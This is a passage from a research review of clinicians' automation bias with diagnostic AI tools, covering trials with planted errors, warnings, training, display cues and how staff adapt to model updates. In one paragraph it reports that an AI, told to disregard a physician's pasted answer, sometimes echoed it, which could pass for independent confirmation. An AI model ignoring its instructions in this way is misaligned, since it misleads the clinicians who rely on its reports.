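This is a reason to take particular care with an update that raises a threshold, because clinicians may find a missing mark harder to overrule than a wrong one. The evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from ten readers who always worked without the tool first and with it second, and who saw far more of its failures than they would in a clinic.

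### When outcomes contradict the tool

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would catch faulty AI advice, such as a bad update might produce, by seeing what happened to their patients. In two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, each physician treated 60 invented patients in turn for an invented disease. An AI system had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

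In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups of patients, but the physicians' average ratings were 69.5 for those labeled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

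The error was hard to see because the physicians acted on the labels, which made the labels appear to come true. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labeled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, purely because more of them got the drug. A physician could have noticed the mistake by comparing only treated patients, but few people do that from memory. Also, about 27 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive were treated, so physicians could see what happened without the drug in only about three.

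The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that did nothing, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it more often to patients falsely labeled highly sensitive than to the others (78% against 37%). They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the patients with this label and 47.2 for the others, although the correct rating was zero.

It would be unfair to call all of this bias, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and had reason to assume that someone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible at first, but argue that the physicians' final ratings should have reflected the recoveries. Neither experiment included a group that received the same labels from a human source. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier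 version that did not attribute the labels to AI, which again fits the view of Zwaan and colleagues. The physicians came from an online survey platform, and their profession was self-reported.

If physicians cannot detect a false label from 60 immediate outcomes, they are unlikely to detect a bad update by watching their own patients' outcomes, which come later and have many other causes. A hospital that relies on clinicians' complaints to identify a bad update may not learn of it for a long time.

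### Good advice that clinicians take or ignore

Physicians benefit from changing their answers when the advice is good. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions, received help from GPT-4 and could then revise their answers. Scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black patient. The trial used only one case and had no group that reconsidered its answers without the AI, but gains of about 18 points are too large for reconsideration alone to explain.

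On the first question in the trial by Goh and colleagues, only 12% of the physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most (62%) chose a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department throughout the study period in 2023, but when Goh and colleagues repeated the prompts on ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. An assistant that had corrected the physicians' most common mistake could therefore have confirmed it after an update. No physician in the trial saw the later answer, so it is unknown how many would have accepted it.

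In other experiments, clinicians failed to benefit from a tool that outperformed them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. How the physicians questioned the model may explain some of that gap, but they clearly left much correct advice unused.

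Under-reliance was common in the eardrum experiment too. When participants were wrong at first and the tool then showed the correct diagnosis, they kept a wrong answer 746 times out of 1,530 (49%). This count is approximate because the table it comes from implies a final accuracy of 70%, while the paper reports 75%. The same participants also gave up about half of their right answers when the tool was wrong, so simply making them more skeptical would have reduced that error but increased under-reliance.

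In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with an AI tool in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. In the 104 they rejected, they were right only 32% of the time. A clinician who always deferred to this tool would have done well, but that habit would become dangerous if the tool got worse.

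Under-reliance may come partly from clinicians treating a score and their own opinion as separate evidence when the two overlap. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions and also failed to consider how much those predictions depended on information they already had. Specialists may be especially reluctant to defer. The pilot experiment with nurses contrasts its results with those of Küper and colleagues, who found that 223 dermatologists mostly trusted their own judgment over AI advice, though they followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice.

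### What experience protects against

Experienced clinicians generally make fewer errors when the advice is wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists given wrong advice were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Students reading radiographic images lost 9.6 points after wrong feedback, compared with 4.8 points for all participants.

But a better result may reflect a better starting point rather than resistance to the tool. These are Hedman and colleagues' figures for the three eardrum photographs with wrong advice:

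| Participants | Correct alone | Correct with the tool | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | −18 |
| Up to 5 years of clinical work | 40% | 24% | −16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | −15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | −20 |

The most experienced doctors lost as many points of accuracy as the other groups, but they were still more accurate at the end because they knew more at the beginning. By Hedman and colleagues' measure of automation bias, these doctors kept their correct answers slightly more often than the other groups but still gave up nearly half of them.

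*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that highlights signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, clinicians still in training were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. The study included only 42 tool-assisted decisions, and the reported figures work out to none of four for the trainees and four of six for the trained clinicians, so one different answer would change either percentage by about 20 points.

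Individuals differ widely even within a specialty. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice, and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. Among the internal and emergency doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be misled. A hospital therefore cannot safely excuse its senior staff from training, or assume it knows which junior doctors need it most.

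Experience also affects how well clinicians judge when to reject advice. In the middle-ear experiment, professors rejected the tool's advice in 34% of disagreements and junior residents in 20%. The final diagnosis was right in 11 of the professors' 26 rejections and 8 of the junior residents' 48.

None of this is experience with the tool itself. After an update, a senior radiologist's expert knowledge should help, but their habits from the old version may not. These experiments cannot show which would have the larger effect, because they mostly used tools that were new to everyone.

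### Explanations and confidence

Explanations might help clinicians spot bad advice, and regulators have encouraged makers to provide them. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they help by showing half of their participants image-based explanations with the AI's predictions. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and by 11.3 points without them. The 2.3-point difference was not significant, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with explanations, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

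Explanations also added little when the advice was good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the AI raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Such a map gives little help if the model's prediction is wrong but based on the right area of the scan.

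Clinicians do not reliably feel less confident when wrong advice misleads them. General practitioners who saw wrong advice about skin lesions became 5.7 points more confident while their accuracy fell by 24 points. In the eardrum experiment, average confidence on the three photographs with wrong advice stayed at 3.2 on a six-point scale while accuracy dropped from 41% to 25%. Participants in the study by Gaube and colleagues, however, were less confident in diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. A hospital could ask staff to seek a second opinion when they feel unsure, but this would miss many of the cases in which they had accepted the tool's wrong advice.

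### Why experiments cannot give a rate for practice

It is tempting to take a figure such as the 54% of right answers that people gave up in the eardrum experiment and apply it to a hospital. The number of patients affected depends first on how often the tool is wrong. If *e* is the share of wrong advice:

net change in accuracy = (1 − *e*) × gain from right advice − *e* × loss from wrong advice

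In the eardrum experiment, the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice were both about 16 points. One piece of advice in seven was wrong, so the net gain was about 11 points. If participants responded to advice in the same way, the net gain would be about 14 points with 5% of the advice wrong, about 6 points with 30% wrong, and zero with 50% wrong. For the general practitioners assessing skin lesions, the loss from wrong advice was 24 points and the gain from right advice was at least 13, so the benefit would disappear when roughly a third of the advice was wrong.

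Researchers who plant errors choose the error rate, *e*. It was 30% in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and 50% in the flawed arm of the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Researchers need many errors to get a clear result from a few dozen participants, but a tool that was wrong this often would not stay in use for long. They also choose which errors to plant. A subtle wrong diagnosis will mislead more people than an absurd one, and the planted errors may not resemble the mistakes a retrained model would make.

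The calculation also assumes that people respond in the same way however common errors are, which is doubtful. Participants who see several obvious mistakes in an hour may become suspicious, while a nurse whose tool has been right for weeks may stop checking, so the experiments may underestimate how often clinicians follow wrong advice. They could just as easily overestimate it. Participants may take less care when no patient is at risk, and they usually cannot catch errors as clinicians sometimes do in practice, by ordering another test, asking a colleague or looking again in the morning.

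Experiments that use a tool's actual mistakes give a more realistic balance of benefit and harm. In the middle-ear experiment, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's advice and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. The tool had disagreed with them in only 13 of those 46 cases. In the other 33, they abandoned a correct diagnosis that the tool had supported, which is not automation bias. The balance would be less favorable at a hospital where the tool performed worse.

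Much of medicine also has no single right answer to count errors against. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested physicians in a physical simulation of an intensive care unit, with a mixture of safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The physicians changed their doses of fluids or blood-pressure drugs in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. But their initial doses for the same patient had varied widely, so it would be hard to prove that many of those changes made the dose better or worse.

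Field data on the net effect of AI advice are better than those on automation bias. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Swedish breast screening to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their workload was 44% lower.

MASAI also provides indirect evidence about omission errors. If radiologists had missed many cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of these interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so a modest increase is possible but a large one is unlikely. These results are much more reassuring than those from Chen's ten readers, but they cover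 only one screening program and one way of using AI. They also do not show how often radiologists followed wrong advice, because the AI's good and bad influences offset each other in the totals.

To measure how often clinicians on a ward follow wrong advice, a hospital would have to record what the clinician thought before seeing the tool's output, what the tool recommended, what the clinician then did and what the patient turned out to have. Few hospitals record what the clinician thought beforehand. The Toronto survey about CHARTwatch alerts came fairly close, but a clinician's disagreement with an alert does not show whether the clinician or the alert was right.

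A real change of version, such as the switch to Epic's second sepsis alert, would be a good opportunity to study how clinicians adjust, but Wong and colleagues measured the alerts and not how staff responded to them. Comparing the time from each alert to the first antibiotic before and after the switch would show whether nurses and doctors had begun to respond faster to the more accurate version. Comparing the time to treatment for patients with sepsis who triggered no alert would show whether staff had begun to rely too much on the absence of an alert.

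## Whether training reduces automation bias

The most impressive figure quoted in favor of training clinicians not to follow wrong advice comes from a trial that did not test training. A course might help clinicians get more from a tool that works well, catch its mistakes, or both. To measure these benefits, researchers have to give the course to only some participants, then test everyone on the same cases. To find out whether a benefit lasts, they have to test people again later.

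### Trials of physicians who already had training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), led the trial *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which enrolled 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan. All took a 20-hour course on using AI tools, which according to LUMS included how to recognize when the AI is wrong. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4o. Both groups could use conventional resources, and each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Among the 58 who finished, diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

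Everyone took the course before randomization, so the 27.5 points are the benefit of giving trained physicians access to the model. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, describes the comparison the same way. The trial did not measure how much the course contributed, if anything, but the abstract of a talk by Qazi, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, credits the whole gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention".

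The earlier US trial in which GPT-4 barely helped physicians seems at first to support that reading. By the figures in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the US physicians captured only about an eighth of the available gain (2 of 16 points). In Pakistan, the model alone scored 11.5 points above the physicians who used it, so they captured about 70% of the available gain. Almost a third of the US physicians had never used generative AI before, so a lack of training might explain the difference.

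But the Pakistani physicians also started from a much lower score and used a newer model. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar improvement without a long course. Seventy US physicians received a brief demonstration, then worked through the same cases as in the earlier US trial with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs and criticize both. Their scores rose from 75% to 82% or 85%, depending on whether the physician or the AI went first. The model alone averaged 87%, so the physicians closed roughly 60% to 80% of the gap. Only 8% of them were new to generative AI, so experience may account for some of the improvement, but a better-designed tool could plausibly have produced much of the gain that Qazi attributes to the course.

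The trial in which Qazi's team planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, has the same limitation, because everyone in it had taken a course. Physicians who got flawed advice scored 14 points lower than those who got error-free advice. (The abstract of the talk describes this gap as a drop relative to unassisted physicians, which is incorrect.) Trained physicians clearly remain susceptible to wrong advice. The course may still have helped them, since untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. To find out, a trial would need trained and untrained physicians, with some of each getting sound advice and the rest getting flawed advice.

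### Warnings and lessons

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each written to fit two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students read an argument for the other that was attributed to ChatGPT. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their answers 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

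The paper's title is a little too strong. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier studies, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. The confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.46 to 2.59) is also consistent with a large effect in either direction. And because both diagnoses fitted each case, changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The trial measured how readily students take advice, not how well they tell good advice from bad.

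A fuller lesson worked better in a flight simulation that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, and in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The 144 participants, all students, worked alone or in pairs. They kept a moving target centered while monitoring gauges and a map, and an automated aid told them when to respond. The aid gave six wrong instructions and missed six events. Everyone knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

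Skitka told some participants that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. Another group also learned about automation bias, including what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Participants told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Those who learned about automation bias followed 2.59, a significant reduction. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did having a second person in the crew.

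The lesson did not significantly reduce omission errors. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to flag.

A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's results are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since even the best-performing group followed more than four in ten wrong instructions. But that group followed a third fewer than the worst-performing group, and a reduction of that size would be well worth having on a ward.

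### Seeing the tool fail

Two experiments in Berlin tested whether people learn more from seeing a tool fail than from hearing that it might (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*; Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010, *Misuse of automation*). In both, engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students to double-check the aid, but only some saw it fail early on.

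| | Early failure that some students saw | Students who later followed a wrong diagnosis | Students who later missed a fault when no alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues (23 students analyzed) | Two faults with no alarm | 74% overall, with no difference between groups | 18% after seeing failures, 80% after a warning only |
| Reichenbach and colleagues (88 students) | One wrong diagnosis | 4.5% after seeing a failure, 20.4% after a warning only | Not tested |

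Students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen the aid miss faults looked up more information while it was silent, at 19 requests a minute compared with 14, but checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the other students did. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention when the aid was silent. They conclude that users need to experience failures of each of a tool's main functions.

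A hospital course that demonstrates only a sepsis tool's false alarms might therefore not help clinicians catch the cases the tool misses. Clinicians may need the most practice with those cases, because Skitka's explanation did not reduce omission errors but direct experience of missed faults did. However, the Berlin experiment had only about a dozen students in each group.

The students who received only a warning caught up after a single failure. When the aid missed a second fault during the test, 22% of them missed it too, compared with 18% of the students who had seen failures in training. On a ward, that first failure could leave a patient with untreated sepsis. The advantage of training here is that staff can experience it in a simulation, where it harms nobody.

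People who check more do not always catch the error. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Five of them had looked at every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. A hospital that measured its training by how often nurses open the chart after an alert would count nurses who looked but still missed the error as successes.

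The evidence on how long the effect lasts covers only about two hours. Students who saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of a long session trusted it much less at first. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid got later diagnoses right, but stayed below that of students who had seen no failure. They kept checking throughout the session, looking at 97% of the relevant readings compared with 92% for the other students, and took no measurably longer to decide. This is encouraging, but both experiments tested students on the same day they saw the failures. A nurse may go for months without noticing a serious error by a tool, and the habit of checking could easily fade in that time.

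Clinicians also have a harder task. In all of these simulations, participants could detect the aid's errors by checking reliable readings. A radiologist who doubts an AI's interpretation of a blurry X-ray has no such readings to check. Training can remind the radiologist to look at the image again, but what they see depends on their knowledge of radiology.

### Practice cases and onboarding

Medical schools can give students some of this experience before they treat patients. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot exercise with 185 second-year students who had not yet started clinical placements. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a case, ranking the possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot.

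Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for the rest. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. Students who did poorly at first gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve and may have benefited simply from considering the case again.

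All the students attended the lecture, so the pilot cannot show whether the lecture prevented any errors. It does suggest that practice without feedback is not enough, because a student who changed a right answer to a wrong one may think the AI helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion after such exercises. This seems sensible, since the teacher can tell each student which changes were mistakes, but a trial would have to test whether students then make fewer of them.

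Gaube and colleagues proposed something similar for working clinicians after their experiment with chest X-rays. Before using a tool, doctors would review a library of cases selected to show its strengths and weaknesses. The researchers called the best format for the library an open research question. The Berlin results suggest that it should include both wrong findings and missed ones. It should also include plenty of correct advice, or doctors may learn to reject whatever the tool recommends. Real errors from the hospital's own version of the tool would be more useful than invented ones, but a library of real errors can go out of date when the tool is retrained.

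### Adding a traffic light

A hospital can also change what clinicians see when they make a decision, but this may not make them better at judging advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Participants overrode 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice. Because correct advice was so much more common, about two-thirds of all overrides were mistakes. The way the advice was displayed affected how often participants followed it, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. Training could have the same weakness, so if a trial counts only commission errors (following wrong advice), clinicians who have just become more suspicious of all advice may appear more skilled.

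Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a display that gives clinicians reason to doubt some recommendations more than others. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. As in their earlier work, all the physicians had training in AI, and the registration required at least ten hours of it. One group also saw two new cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, displayed as a number and a traffic light. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

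The rating came from three language models, each of which judged how likely the recommendation was to be right. The registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, and gives the planned rule for the colors:

- red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests
- orange if it was above that accuracy but below 100%
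- green only if it was 100%

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 85%. Ratings of 70%, 80% and 90% average 80%, so the light is red. Ratings of 90%, 95% and 100% average 95%, so it is orange. A green light would require a rating of 100% from all three models.

The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light probably mattered more. Skitka's "Verify" prompt and the warning in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues were the same every time and made no difference, whereas the traffic light could direct attention to particular cases. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from catching errors, because the score covered all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the cues made no difference to those three, the gain on the flawed cases was about 15 points. But the physicians may have made better use of sound advice once they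 had a reason to trust it.

The planted errors may have made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in practice. People wrote these errors into the recommendations, so the three models were not especially likely to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, similar models may make the same mistake and rate the answer highly. This is especially likely for GPT-5.1, which would be rating its own advice.

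Both cues also depend on particular versions of the models. If the vendor replaces ChatGPT-5.1, the accuracy figure on the screen describes a model that is no longer in use. Correcting the figure would also move the boundary between red and orange. If the new model in the example had an accuracy of 92%, a recommendation with an average rating of 90% would change from orange to red, even if the recommendation and all three ratings stayed the same.

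Updates to the rating models can change the colors too. If a new version of one model gives more cautious ratings, more lights will turn red even though ChatGPT's advice is no worse. A physician who has learned roughly how often orange advice is wrong would have to relearn it. Before any of these models changes, a hospital would need to test the old and new versions on cases with known answers and check how often the advice is right under each color.

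Clinicians see a cue of this kind at the moment of decision and do not have to remember a lesson, but they can apply what they learn in a course to tools without a traffic light. No result here shows which would help more for the same money, because the nudge trial gave extra cues to people who already had training. A trial that randomized clinicians to cues or training could answer that.

### Judging before seeing the advice

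Another approach is for clinicians to record their own answer before they see the tool's. This gives them an independent judgment to compare with the advice, so they cannot simply adopt the first plausible diagnosis on the screen. The trial by Everett and colleagues compared physicians who read the AI's analysis first with physicians who answered the case on their own, then decided whether to revise their answers after seeing it.

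Judging the case before seeing the AI's analysis did not help the physicians. Those who saw the analysis first scored 3.0 points higher overall, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). They scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot show whether judging first protects against wrong advice, the main reason for doing so.

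Physicians who made their own judgment first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first, though the 57-second difference was not statistically significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour to the day of a doctor who sees 20 patients.

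The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system with the case, and the AI's list of diagnoses then included all three of theirs in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI sometimes used the physician's answer even though it had been instructed to disregard it. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. To avoid this, the software should produce its answer before it receives the clinician's.

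Judging first may also cause under-reliance, because people tend to defend an answer once they have given it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions clearly improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. The effect does not seem to be universal, since the physicians who judged first in the trial by Everett and colleagues still gained 6.8 points from the AI. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and otherwise stayed the same.

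Answering before seeing advice doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice either. The medical students in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues also answered first, and they rarely changed their minds. But the participants in the eardrum experiment had already diagnosed every photograph on their own, and they still gave up more than half of their right answers when the fictitious tool was wrong. They saw the photographs again in a different order and may have forgotten their first diagnoses, so showing those diagnoses beside the advice might have helped.

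Judging a case before seeing the tool's output is easiest to justify where a wrong decision would be serious and the clinician can reach a reasonable opinion without the tool. For example, a radiologist can read a mammogram before turning on the AI's marks. This approach is much harder to apply to a sepsis alert, because the alert may be the reason a nurse looks at the patient at all.

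## Refreshing training after an update

Bansal and colleagues built an online game to study compatibility. Unlike the researchers who tested warnings and lessons, they changed the tool after people had learned to use it. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each a simulated AI partner called Marvin.

Players had to decide whether each box in a series was defective. They could accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but paid nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even. To make money, players had to work out which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. They could not learn to judge the boxes themselves, because the right answers were random.

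After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and their results improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on boxes it had previously got right. These players did worse than those who kept the old Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

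The payoffs help explain this. Suppose a player knows exactly which 20 boxes in 100 Marvin gets wrong, computes those and accepts the rest. The player earns $3.20. In the worst case, the update leaves 15 errors, all on boxes the player trusts. A player who doesn't notice accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents. If the 15 errors are all on boxes the player already computes, the player still earns $3.20, and learning which five boxes had become safe would raise that only to $3.40. Missing a new error costs much more than missing a correction. The same should hold in medicine wherever a wrong decision does far more harm than an unnecessary check, so a refresher should cover new errors first.

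The game differs greatly from work on a ward. The players had no expertise, the errors followed a simple rule, and "compute" gave them a perfect answer, which clinicians don't have. Players also learned immediately whether each decision was right, which probably made relearning much faster than it would be with patients.

### Later experiments on changing tools

People can adapt slowly even when a tool gets much worse. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with AI advice. In one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 trials. These participants made good moves 70% of the time in the ten trials before the drop, 21% in the next five, and 33% in the last five. The quality of their first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not fall in the same way, so the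 loss came from following the AI. Only 4 of the 48 participants whose earlier results were good enough to compare got back to 90% of their previous level. A hospital would withdraw a tool that bad, so the experiment is little guide to how much performance would fall after an ordinary update.

Users may not notice when a model changes. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to match Civil War portraits using facial recognition software that switched at random between an older model and a newer, better one. After each search, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 49% of the time, even though the older model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the newer one 20. The photo usually changed between searches too, so participants could attribute the difference to the photo, just as a doctor might attribute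 a changed score to the patient. The newer model also helped less than it could have. Participants found 63% of the available matches with it, compared with 56% with the older model, and the matches they chose were no more likely to be right.

In a second study by the same researchers, ten regular users of a photo-identification site could switch between an old model and a new one. They knew which was new but weren't told how the two differed. Over two weeks they preferred the new model for 54 of 100 photos and the old one for 27, and found both useful for the rest. They also invented contradictory explanations of how the models differed. One user thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. Clinicians on a hospital ward who are told only that there is a "new version" could react the same way.

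No published experiment seems to have changed a tool's version partway through and measured clinicians' decisions before and after. The closest may be the pilot experiment in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, where 68 nurses and physicians judged 21 AI recommendations and learned after each one whether it was correct. Although more than half of the recommendations were wrong, participants' trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale from the first case to the last, and only in one of the two sets of cases. This suggests that feedback alone does not quickly make clinicians wary, but every case was different, so participants had no pattern of errors to learn.

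### How slowly experience teaches

A clinician who gets no training after an update can still learn about new errors by running into them. If an error affects a share *p* of the clinician's cases, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* cases is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an error affects 2% of cases, a clinician must see 149 cases to have a 95% chance of encountering it. The clinician also has to find out that the tool was wrong. A doctor who sends a patient home on a tool's advice may never hear that the patient went to another hospital two days later. One known error also proves little, since every tool makes some. The table assumes that a clinician needs either one or three known errors to suspect a problem.

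| | Cases for a 95% chance of one known error | Cases for a 95% chance of three |
|---|---|---|
| Every error comes to light | 149 | 313 |
| One error in four comes to light | 598 | about 1,260 |

At ten relevant cases a working day, 149 cases take three weeks and 1,260 take about six months. By then the tool will have made about 25 errors of this kind in that clinician's patients. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the clinician remembers all three known errors and sees what they have in common. Clinicians may never discover some errors. For example, Hatherley points out that sepsis has no universally accepted definition or test. He also expects users to adapt more slowly when they can't see how a model's reasoning has changed.

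Colleagues can learn faster if they report doubtful results to the same place. Twenty clinicians who each see ten cases a day would together see 1,260 cases in a little over a working week. A prepared set of cases could show each of them three of the new errors in ten minutes.

### How aviation trains pilots for a new variant

Airlines have a similar problem when pilots move between versions of the same aircraft. Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for airlines, crew who have qualified and served on one type of airplane need "differences training" before they do the same job on a variation of it, if the FAA finds it necessary. This training covers everything in the full initial course for that airplane that applies to the person's duties, except what the FAA finds unnecessary. The default is therefore to teach a subject unless someone justifies skipping it, which is the reverse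 of the usual practice in hospitals.

The amount of training depends on the difference. The FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2013) sets out five levels:

| Level | How pilots learn the difference |
|---|---|
| A | Reading on their own, such as a bulletin or a revised page of the manual |
| B | A lecture, video or computer course |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular aircraft systems |
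| D | Practice of particular maneuvers in a more complete training device |
| E | Practice in an advanced full flight simulator or the aircraft |

The guidance uses separate scales for checking what pilots have learned and for keeping them current. It also treats a move from the old variant to the new one separately from a move back, because one direction may be harder than the other. European licensing rules generally require a pilot who has not flown a variant for two years to repeat the differences training or pass a check.

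This system depends on somebody spotting the differences that matter. The FAA originally set level B for pilots moving from the previous generation of the Boeing 737 to the 737 MAX, so a computer course was enough. That training did not describe MCAS, new software that could push the airplane's nose down without a pilot's command. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the FAA then required simulator training. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it used the maker's list of changes to decide how much training an update needs, without testing how the tool now behaves.

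Training staff after an update is in some ways harder for hospitals than for airlines. Engineers can list the differences between two aircraft system by system, while a retrained model may differ from its previous version in ways that show up only across thousands of patients. A nurse may use eight tools that change several times a year, and no regulator decides how much training each change needs.

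### A scheme for clinical tools

Hospitals could borrow the idea of levels without the whole apparatus. The scheme below is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts with four questions about the update:

- Does the tool have a new purpose, or is it now meant for different patients?
- Does it need different data, or behave differently when data are missing?
- Has the threshold changed, or does an alert or the absence of one now mean something else?
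- Is the tool newly weak in some group of patients?

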